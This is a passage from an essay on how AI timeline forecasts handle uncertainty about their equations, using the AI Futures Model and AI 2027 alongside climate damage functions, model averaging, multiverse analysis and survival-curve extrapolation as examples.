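One reason forecasters vary structure less often than parameters is that it takes more work. To vary a parameter, a modeller replaces one number with a range, whereas a new equation needs new code, new data and an explanation for readers. The AI Futures Project named the time needed to implement and document changes as one reason its August update was late. Its November update came out five days after METR's assessment, so selecting runs from the existing model was much more practical than rebuilding it.

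Another reason is that parameters often lose their meaning when an equation changes. The speed-up route, for example, has no parameter for the horizon an automated coder needs, and the forecaster has to estimate how fast the speed-up is growing instead. Each new structure therefore requires new guesses, and it can be hard to tell whether the equation or the guesses changed the result.

Forecasters also have no obvious range of structures to draw from. They can ask experts for low, middle and high estimates of a doubling time, but there is no middle estimate between a sigmoid and a feedback loop. They can assign weights to different structures, as Cotra and the AI Futures Project did, but only after someone has thought of the alternatives.

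Reviewers tend to concentrate on parameters too. On the AI Futures Model's website, readers can change five key parameters beneath the main graphs and see how the forecast dates change, but they would have to rewrite the model to test a different research equation. Froolow found the same habit when teaching health economists, who examined simplified numbers closely but often overlooked simplified structures. Readers can dispute a number they see on the screen, but they need to know how companies train AI to notice that a model leaves out retraining time.

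## Are these choices subjective, and are they hidden?

Some critics of AI forecasts argue that the choice of equations lets forecasters put their own opinions into the result without readers noticing. The argument has four steps:

1. The evidence is compatible with several functional forms.
2. Those forms give materially different forecasts.
3. Forecasters therefore have to use judgement to choose a form, and that judgement determines part of the result.
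4. Readers miss this because the published range covers only uncertainty about parameters.

Several very different curves fit the time-horizon measurements about equally well, but the evidence rules out others, such as linear growth or a four-hour ceiling.

Different functional forms sometimes give similar forecasts. Jones and Tonetti's three assumptions about full automation lead to almost the same growth for about 75 years, so a forecast for 2050 barely depends on which is right. But the date when AI time horizons reach 125 years depends heavily on the curve chosen. Critics therefore have to show how much a particular forecast changes with the functional form. If it changes a lot, judgement determines part of the result. Averaging several forms still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the forms and their weights.

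### Arbitrary choices and matters of judgement

Calling a choice subjective can mean that it is arbitrary, that it rests on judgement, or that the forecaster wanted a particular answer. The forecasters conceded that the exact accelerating curve in the April 2025 forecast was fairly arbitrary.

More often, forecasters have reasons for their choices that others can dispute. For instance, someone who doubts the AI Futures Model's assumption that AI will eventually do every coding task can name tasks they think will always need people.

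Defenders of the models can also argue that theory leaves forecasters much less freedom than critics suppose. Economists developed the standard research equation long before anyone applied it to AI, to explain why growth had not sped up as the number of researchers rose. Physical limits imply that progress must eventually level off. If AI will one day match people at tasks of every length, time horizons must eventually grow faster than any exponential. Forecasters can also draw analogies from other technologies, such as computer chips, which kept improving exponentially while research got harder.

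These constraints are real, but most of them concern the long run. A ceiling of unknown height and an acceleration with no specified start date are compatible with almost any forecast for the next five years. Theories can also conflict. The continuous research equation allows AI progress to reach infinity at a finite date, but Ord's version, which includes a minimum generation time, does not. Forecasters still have to judge which theory applies to AI, although that choice is better informed than picking a curve because it is simple.

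### The dispute over climate damage functions

Economists have had a similar argument about climate policy. Integrated assessment models combine models of the climate and the economy. Governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. One equation in these models, the damage function, converts a rise in temperature into lost output. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called most of these functions "completely made up".

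The economist William Nordhaus's DICE model, for example, multiplies output by

L(T) = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²),

where *T* is warming in degrees Celsius. Pindyck argued that no economic theory implies this form and that no data show what several degrees of warming would do to an economy. Modellers therefore choose π₁ and π₂ to match the common view that moderate warming would cost a few per cent of output. Nordhaus supported his values with a report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had taken its figures from a survey of such models.

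Some modellers respond by drawing the parameters at random in a Monte Carlo simulation. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, argued that this can't make up for not knowing the equation, and gave the example of replacing T² with T³. The table shows results for both powers, with π₁ set to zero, and for an exponential form, exp(−βT²), that the economist Martin Weitzman suggested. Each function gives a 3% loss of output at 3 °C.

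| Warming | Loss with T² | Loss with Weitzman's exponential | Loss with T³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 1.4% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 3 °C | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 5 °C | 7.9% | 8.1% | 12.5% |
| 7 °C | 14% | 15% | 28% |

At 2 °C the functions are within half a percentage point of each other, but at 7 °C the cubic gives twice the loss of the quadratic. Weitzman's exponential stays close to the quadratic throughout, so changing the equation doesn't always change the result much.

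Pindyck also thought that warming should reduce the growth rate of output rather than its level, and cited data from 136 countries in support. This difference could matter more than the choice between T² and T³. A 2% loss in the level of output stays at 2%, whereas cutting annual growth from 2% to 1.9% lowers output by about 9% after a century.

Modellers had openly acknowledged that their evidence was weak. Nordhaus (2011), in *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling*, called knowledge of climate damages "very meager". Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, replied to Pindyck that researchers were increasingly basing damage functions on data, such as the effects of weather on growth and of hurricanes on property, but accepted that the data covered only relatively small changes in climate.

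They also argued that governments need a number. In 2006 the American agency that sets fuel-economy standards gave no value to cutting carbon dioxide emissions because it considered the estimates too uncertain. A federal court rejected this in 2008, saying the value was "certainly not zero". Leaving climate damage out of the calculation had the same effect as assuming there was none. This is a strong argument for using some damage function, but it doesn't make any particular function more reliable at 7 °C.

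Pindyck himself says that one parameter, the discount rate, matters more than the choice of model. It sets how much future losses count today and is often calculated as δ + η*g*, where δ is impatience, *g* is economic growth, and η is how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. With growth of 2%, Nordhaus's values (δ = 1.5%, η = 2) give a discount rate of 5.5%, and those of the economist Nicholas Stern (δ = 0, η = 1) give 2%. At these rates, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about 47 cents today for Nordhaus and $14 for Stern. Pindyck attributes most of the gap between their estimates of the social cost of carbon, $11 a ton for Nordhaus and over $200 for Stern, to this difference in discount rates.

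Metcalf and Stock also found the differences between models striking, but the discount rate had a large effect in the official US estimates they reviewed. Lowering it from 5% to 2.5% raised the cost of a ton emitted in 2020 from $12 to $62.

AI forecasts can also depend mainly on one parameter, as Tadepalli's simulation depended on efficiency growth, so the functional form may not always matter most. But a ranking of parameters holds only for the equations that produced it, and Tadepalli's model had no equation for experiment compute. Even the formula for the discount rate depends on a functional form for social welfare, in which η measures both aversion to risk and aversion to inequality between generations.

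In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) adjusted the published estimates of that cost to match experts' views on model structure and discounting. The average came to $283 a ton, higher than most official figures, with a 90% range of $32 to $874. The result still depends on judgement, but it draws on many experts who were asked an explicit question.

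### Where can readers find the choices?

A structural choice can be hidden because nobody states it, because the forecaster states it but never varies it, or because it appears only in the code. AI forecasts contain examples of each:

| Choice | Where readers could find it |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time (April 2025 forecast) | in the text, but the same in every run that used this curve |
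| How AI's speed-up of research grows between its start and end values (April 2025 forecast) | precise formula only in the code |
| Progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms (AI Futures Model) | implicit in the model, until Lifland pointed it out in August 2026 |
| New algorithms take effect without retraining (AI Futures Model, before August 2026) | nowhere, because the developers had not noticed it |

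Assumptions in a model's code are fairly easy to find for someone willing to read it. The April 2025 model had only about 300 lines of code, according to titotal, who also credited the forecasters with being open to criticism. But most readers will never look at the code, and an assumption that the developers themselves have missed is much harder to find.

Written descriptions can also be wrong. The AI Futures Project's supplementary materials implied that its dates allowed for non-technical delays, such as government action to slow AI down. In August 2026 the project admitted that its forecasters had not thought much about this and that some had assumed the opposite. The project now gives its dates on the explicit assumption that progress is as fast as technically feasible.

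It is harder to say what readers notice. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were somewhat later. If readers needed the headline date explained, probably few of them examined the growth curve.

Many models publish ranges that cover only uncertainty about parameters, but some final forecasts also allow for errors in the model's structure. In August 2026 the AI Futures Model, with Halstead's parameters, gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown factors. Lifland also moved the model's dates later, partly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes. Because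 these adjustments are intuitive, readers can see their size but cannot check how the forecasters arrived at them.

### The case for publishing imperfect models

People who reject these models still make structural assumptions when they form expectations about AI. Someone who says AI won't automate coding before 2040 is assuming something about how fast progress will continue and what might slow it. Without equations, that person can change the assumption between conversations, possibly without anyone noticing.

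Lifland similarly defended publishing the April 2025 model, arguing that any forecast covering all the important factors needs some intuitive estimates, and that publishing a model lets others see where those estimates enter and criticise them. After publication, titotal and others found faults, and correcting them moved Lifland's median by more than two years. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues published their update quickly, warned that it might contain modelling errors and asked for corrections. Twelve days later Tadepalli publicly challenged one of its structural assumptions.

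One critic who debated Lifland online did not object to publishing such models, but wanted the assumptions that most constrain the result to appear prominently rather than in appendices, along with tests of what happens when they change. Lifland agreed that more tests would ideally have been better. But they would have taken much longer, and Lifland expected the conclusion about whether 2027 was plausible to stay much the same. The critic disagreed, and readers could not tell who was right without the tests.

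Pindyck goes further and objects that a complicated model makes opinions look like science. He would instead ask experts for the probabilities of a few catastrophic outcomes. In his example, a 20% chance of losing 10% of output, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing 50% give an expected loss of 7.5%. Dividing the present value of avoiding such losses by the emission cuts required gives a rough social cost of carbon.

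Metcalf and Stock doubted that a panel barred from using integrated assessment models could produce a transparent and replicable estimate. They added that many of the relevant experts had formed their opinions by building such models. Pindyck's method also has a functional form. It divides total benefits by total emission cuts, which gives every ton the same value, although the tons that push the climate past a tipping point might do far more damage than the rest. Still, readers can find that assumption in one line of arithmetic, which is an advantage over a model with dozens of equations.

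*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* defended the April 2025 forecast against titotal, arguing that titotal sometimes went too far in demanding that models match past data. This objection is partly fair, because a close fit to past data isn't enough to choose between titotal's own two accelerating curves. But when the data isn't enough, forecasters need to give some other reason for their curve.

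In another reply, someone who works on AI governance accepted the technical criticism but questioned titotal's advice to make plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, because such plans may not exist. Someone who expects artificial general intelligence within a few years might go into state-level policy now, while someone who expects it in thirty years might build expertise first. Carrying on as before also relies on a forecast, usually an unstated one. This is a good argument for taking early dates seriously, but it requires only a reasonable chance of an early date and doesn't justify relying on one model's median.

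### Could forecasters check their equations for bias?

Forecasters who expect rapid progress might favour assumptions that predict it, even without meaning to. The AI Futures Project's forecasters acknowledged in August 2026 that their existing views might have biased their parameters. They had tried not to look at the model's results before setting them, though Lifland had seen results from the simplified speed-up model.

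Not looking at the resulting date is only a partial safeguard, because the simplified model uses just three numbers and a forecaster can roughly work out the date in their head. Kokotajlo said he had not done this. He also chose one value that made his forecast later. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the excess speed-up from AI was doubling about every 3.5 months, but he used 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. With his other estimates unchanged, 3.5 months would have put the automated coder 15 months away instead of 21. Deferring to colleagues can correct one person's bias, but it also makes the forecasters' estimates less independent.

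Equations are harder to choose without knowing how they will affect the answer. Anyone who makes each doubling shorter than the last knows before running the model that this will make the forecast date earlier. Modellers also run a model many times while building it, and they are more likely to look for mistakes when the result surprises them. A mistake that produces a plausible date can easily go uncorrected, as the wrong averaging formula in the April 2025 code did until after publication.

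Rejecting an equation because of its results is sometimes reasonable. Davidson doubted low values of σ because they would let superintelligent researchers achieve so little, and there are reasons to share that doubt whatever one thinks about timelines. But if a forecaster rejects an equation only because it gives 2045 instead of 2030, the model no longer provides independent evidence about the date.

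As a partial check, forecasters could list the equations they consider plausible, with their reasons for each, before writing any code, and then publish the results of all of them. They could also ask someone who expects much slower or faster progress to choose the equations. Whoever chooses would still know roughly whether each equation makes the forecast date earlier or later, but the original forecasters could no longer quietly drop equations whose results they disliked.

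The AI Futures Project's largest structural change, in December 2025, moved its forecast dates years later, which would be surprising if it had simply wanted early dates. Lifland also recalls that his personal median for the superhuman coder was 2030 when the earlier timelines model gave December 2028. This evidence makes deliberate tuning towards early dates less likely, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all the forecasters share. Checks for motivated choices also might not have revealed the missing retraining time, since the developers had left it out without noticing.

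## How can a forecast include uncertainty about its own structure?

Forecasters who find several equations plausible can combine them in one forecast or report a result for each. One way to combine them is to use a wider equation that contains the rivals. In the worked example, where a 2-hour time horizon has to reach 2,048 hours, the wider equation makes each doubling take *q* times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes between 3 and 5 months and *q* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, the chance of reaching the target within 36 months is 39%. If the range for *q* starts at 0.8 instead, the chance is 59%. No range for *q* allows for a ceiling on the time horizon. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, consider a wider family of models the ideal solution but warn that building one can take a lot of thought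 and computation.

### Weighted mixtures

In a mixture, the forecaster keeps the rival equations separate, runs a simulation for each, and averages the results using a probability for each equation. In the worked example, let the first doubling again take between 3 and 5 months, with every value equally likely. If all doublings take equally long, the horizon reaches the target within 36 months only if each takes 3.6 months or less, which has a 30% chance. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, even the slowest run takes 33 months, so the chance is 100%. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, it is 0%. The mixture then depends on the weights:

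| Constant doublings | Shrinking doublings | Ceiling | Chance within 36 months | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 45% | month 38 |
| 70% | 10% | 20% | 31% | month 41 |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 76% | month 29 |

The forecaster's judgement is now visible in the weights, so readers who disagree can change them and recalculate. For example, moving 10 points of weight from constant to shrinking doublings raises the answer by 7 points. However, the mixture covers only the curves on the list. The average also hides how far apart the three curves are, since none of them gives a chance near 45%.

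Forecasters can update the weights as evidence comes in. In Bayesian model averaging, they multiply each equation's weight by the probability it gave to the observed data, averaged over its possible parameters, and then rescale the weights to add up to 100%. Suppose the forecaster starts with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and measurements are typically off by a factor of 2. The horizon at month 24 then measures 830 hours, exactly what shrinking doublings predict if the first takes 4 months. If the forecaster knew that the first doubling took 4 months, the weight on shrinking doublings would rise from 30% to 95%. If the forecaster knew only that it took between 3 and 5 months, the weight would rise to just 57%, because a constant doubling time of 3 months predicts 512 hours, which is not far from 830.

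Yao and colleagues point out that these weights can depend heavily on parameter ranges that hardly affect each model's own forecast. Suppose the forecaster had allowed each doubling to be anywhere from 0% to 20% shorter than the last, and the data pointed clearly to about 10%. Widening the range to 0% to 100% would leave the fitted curve almost unchanged but cut the probability that this model assigned to the data to a fifth of its earlier value. The model's weight would fall from 30% to 8%, while the other two weights would rise from 50% to 66% and from 20% to 26%. The combined chance of reaching the target would fall from 45% to 28%.

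Bayesian averaging also assumes that one of the candidate models is true. If none is, nearly all the weight goes to the model closest to the truth as data accumulate, and the forecast becomes as narrow as if the forecaster had considered only that model.

Yao and colleagues therefore recommend stacking, which chooses the weights that make the mixture predict best. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability each model gave the omitted observation. After doing this for every observation, the analyst finds the weights that give the mixture the highest average log probability on the omitted observations.

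Suppose model A gives 60 of 100 held-out observations a probability of 80% and the other 40 a probability of 20%, while model B does the reverse. Bayesian averaging essentially multiplies each model's probabilities together, which makes A about a trillion times as likely as B. Stacking gives A two thirds of the weight and B one third, because B does well where A does badly.

Stacking only works if the models make different predictions about the data the analyst holds out. Moss's four paths for AI ability scored almost equally well on such data, so stacking would have had little basis for choosing weights. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that the Bayesian justification for stacking fails when nobody can write down the true model, as in forecasts of AI. Other statisticians have still used stacking successfully in such cases.

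### Models with a common ancestor

Climate scientists have combined rival models for decades. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, research groups run their models on the same scenarios, and for a long time analysts mostly weighted the models equally. But the groups borrow code from one another and check their models against the same observations. Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011) that 24 models were equivalent to only about eight independent ones. If the errors of every pair of models had a correlation of just 0.09, averaging 24 models would reduce the error no more than averaging eight independent ones.

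Near-copies of a curve also distort the average. In the worked example, equal weights on the three curves give a 43% chance of reaching the target within 36 months. If the forecaster adds a near-copy of the curve with shrinking doubling times and keeps the weights equal, the chance rises to 58% without any new evidence. Most of the large AI forecasting models compared earlier use the same research equation from Jones, so an average of them would count that equation several times.

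For its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change stopped relying on the raw spread of model results for its main temperature projections. In the newest models, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide ranged from 1.8 °C to 5.6 °C, and some of the most sensitive ones overestimated recent warming. The panel combined the models with observed warming and other evidence, and judged the likely range to be 2.5 °C to 4 °C. Climate scientists could do this because they had more than a century of temperature records.

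### Running every defensible analysis

Some methods avoid weights. In the 1980s the economist Edward Leamer proposed extreme bounds analysis, in which researchers rerun a statistical estimate with many combinations of control variables and report the highest and lowest results. If the two have opposite signs, the finding is fragile. Xavier Sala-i-Martin objected in 1997 that almost no finding could pass this test, because a single odd combination is enough to make a finding fail. He looked at the whole distribution of estimates instead.

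A multiverse analysis also shows the whole distribution. Researchers list every decision in the analysis and the defensible options for each, then run all the combinations. In the worked example, a forecaster might be unsure about the curve, the length of the first doubling and whether the target should be 2,048 hours or only 256. Two options each for the target and the first doubling, combined with the three curves, give 12 results, in months:

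| Curve | 256 hours, first doubling 3 months | 256 hours, 5 months | 2,048 hours, 3 months | 2,048 hours, 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doublings | 21 | 35 | 30 | 50 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 16 | 26 | 20 | 33 |
| Ceiling at 1,000 hours | 22 | 37 | never | never |

In the table, the ceiling hardly affects the lower target but rules out the higher one. Eight of the 12 results are within 36 months, but this does not mean the probability is two thirds. Unless someone assigns weights, the share depends on how many variants of each idea the forecaster included. For example, adding a fourth curve, with each doubling 15% shorter than the last, would raise the share to 12 out of 16.

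Even complete agreement across a multiverse can be misleading if every analysis uses the same faulty data. The software package *RobustiPy* runs such analyses automatically, and its developers tried it on a study of networking and feelings of moral impurity. The study measured moral impurity with seven survey items, which can be averaged in 127 combinations. The results from the published data appeared to support the study's main hypothesis. But the journal had retracted the study after Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, raised concerns that someone had altered the data.

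A multiverse also includes only the options its designer thinks of, so some researchers have given the same data to many teams. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams (61 analysts) whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

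Part of this spread came from the question rather than the methods. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the teams had interpreted an unclear question in four different ways. AI forecasters have the same problem when they use "AGI" to mean different systems. A mixture of their forecasts would average answers to different questions, so they need to agree on a milestone first.

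Vague questions may not explain all the variation between teams' results. According to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, 95% of the variation in the results of another many-team project, led by Nate Breznau, could not be traced to any identifiable decision. In the cardiovascular study, the only two analysts who chose one regression method worked at the same institute, so even separate teams may not be fully independent.

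In a more recent and much larger project, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 studies chosen at random within categories. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% came within 0.2. A larger share, 74%, reached the same conclusion as the original study, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found the opposite effect.

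For a forecast of a date, the agreement on effect sizes is probably the more relevant figure. Teams forecasting AI might differ even more than the analysts in these projects did, because they have to extend curves beyond their data instead of estimating effects within it.

### Reporting each structure separately

Health economists often have to extend curves too. A cancer trial may follow patients for only a few years, but a health service deciding whether to pay for the drug needs to know how long patients will live on average. Suppose 71% of patients are alive after one year and 50% after two. An exponential curve and a log-logistic curve can both fit these points. Under the exponential, 3% of patients are alive after ten years and average survival is 2.9 years. Under the log-logistic, 11% are alive after ten years and average survival is about 8 years, before any allowance for deaths from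 other causes.

Health economists call rerunning a model with different equations structural sensitivity analysis. In his guidance for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses medicines for England's health service, Nicholas Latimer tells modellers to compare several standard curves and check the extrapolations against longer-term data and doctors' expectations. He had reviewed 45 cancer appraisals and found that modellers seldom chose their curves systematically. AI forecasters can also compare curves, but checking them against longer-term data is harder because no earlier technology has taken over its own research.

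A committee that sees a separate result for each curve can discuss which is most believable. If the drug is worth buying under every curve, the committee doesn't need weights. But if the decision depends on the curve, someone has to judge how likely each one is. In the worked example, a government given separate results would see a 0%, 30% or 100% chance of reaching the target within 36 months, depending on the curve. This describes the disagreement accurately, but a government with a limited budget would still have to decide how much to spend on preparing. Publishing the separate results next to a mixture shows the disagreement and helps with that decision, since readers can apply their own weights.

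### Allowing for errors nobody has identified

All of these methods need someone to name the alternatives, but Kennedy and O'Hagan's error term, whose size comes from the model's past misses, can allow for structures that nobody has thought of. In the worked example, adding a typical error of 12 months in either direction raises the chance of reaching the target within 36 months from 30% to 38% with constant doublings and lowers it from 100% to 79% with shrinking ones. With the ceiling, the chance stays at 0% because the target is never reached, so there is no date for the error to shift.

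The size of past errors is a poor guide to future errors if the model is about to fail in a new way. Errors may also be mostly in one direction. In a debate about a 1.6% estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, a commenter argued that a model in which many separate steps must all go wrong is biased towards low estimates. If so, allowing for other structures should raise the estimate, while a symmetrical error term would mostly widen the range.

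AI forecasters usually adjust for unknown errors by intuition, as Lifland and colleagues did in August 2026. Lifland made a smaller allowance for undiscovered mistakes than he had with the previous model, because the new one had been tested more. He also expected shortages of training data to slow progress. He adjusted the forecast toward faster progress after full coding automation, because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and production.

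Kokotajlo adjusted in the other direction, moving his date one month earlier to reflect how closely events had followed the *AI 2027* scenario.

Halstead cut the model's probabilities for 2030 and 2035 by about ten percentage points. This is roughly equivalent to giving a weight of one in seven to an unnamed slower model that gives an automated coder no chance of arriving by 2030 and a 20% chance by 2035. Stating the adjustment this way makes it easier to question, because a critic could ask what might delay an automated coder that long and whether one in seven is too much or too little.

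Halstead used more explicit rules for the time from the automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To allow for the automation of hardware research, Halstead capped each simulation run at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. A run that originally took seven years would still take seven in half of cases, five in a quarter and two in a quarter. To allow for unknown steps that can't be rushed, Halstead also gave each run a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum. The numbers are guesses, but anyone can replace them and rerun the calculation.

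An adjustment is more than a guess if the forecaster gives a reason for its direction, bases its size on something other than the desired answer, and applies the same rule to results they like and results they dislike. A record of whether earlier adjustments helped would be better still, but it can be hard to interpret. In August 2026, Lifland thought he had been right to move the earlier model's date for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced system, to arrive in 2027. If they are right, the earlier model's date was too late and the adjustment increased the error.

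### Could past scores set the weights?

In principle, forecasters could set the weights by scoring each structure on its past predictions. They would record each structure's predictions at regular intervals and give more weight to those that assigned higher probabilities to what happened. But the evidence builds slowly. In the worked example, suppose the first doubling is known to take 4 months and the horizon at month 12 is exactly what shrinking doublings predict. The weight on shrinking doublings rises only from 30% to 32%. The evidence becomes strong at month 24, but if doublings are shrinking, the horizon will reach the target just two months later.

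A forecast can also score badly because of a wrong parameter. In a discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a commenter quoted Scott Alexander's retrospective on Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts. According to Alexander, they had been close on companies' spending and the price of computing power, but had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year when the actual figure was 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a fourfold and a 240-fold improvement. Scoring only the final dates would have penalised their equations for this mistake, so forecasters need to score the intermediate quantities as well.

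A forecast's score also depends on how its graders combine the individual predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened. Averaging by category, they found that progress had run at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% of that pace and the median was 84%. Something that the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take 41 months at the lowest of these rates and 29 months at the highest. They preferred the lower figures, though newer data later raised their estimate to 75%, the figure Kokotajlo used in August.

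The score is much worse on other measures. According to Naam, the 80%-success time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. Forecasters could therefore end up favouring fast curves if they trained their weights on benchmarks, or slow ones if they used companies' internal figures. To avoid choosing a measure after the fact, they would have to commit to one before seeing the results.

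Track records are easier to find for forecasters than for equations. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to give less weight to forecasts that assume slow progress, but a weaker one than the number of forecasters suggests. If progress sped up for one unexpected reason, everyone who missed it made the same mistake, so their errors amount to little more than one observation.

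Even a long record would train only some of the weights. Forecasters can score predictions about coding and AI research now, but they have no results against which to score predictions about what happens once AI outperforms human researchers, the stage Tadepalli considers most disputed. For that stage, the weights will still have to come from arguments about which equations are plausible.
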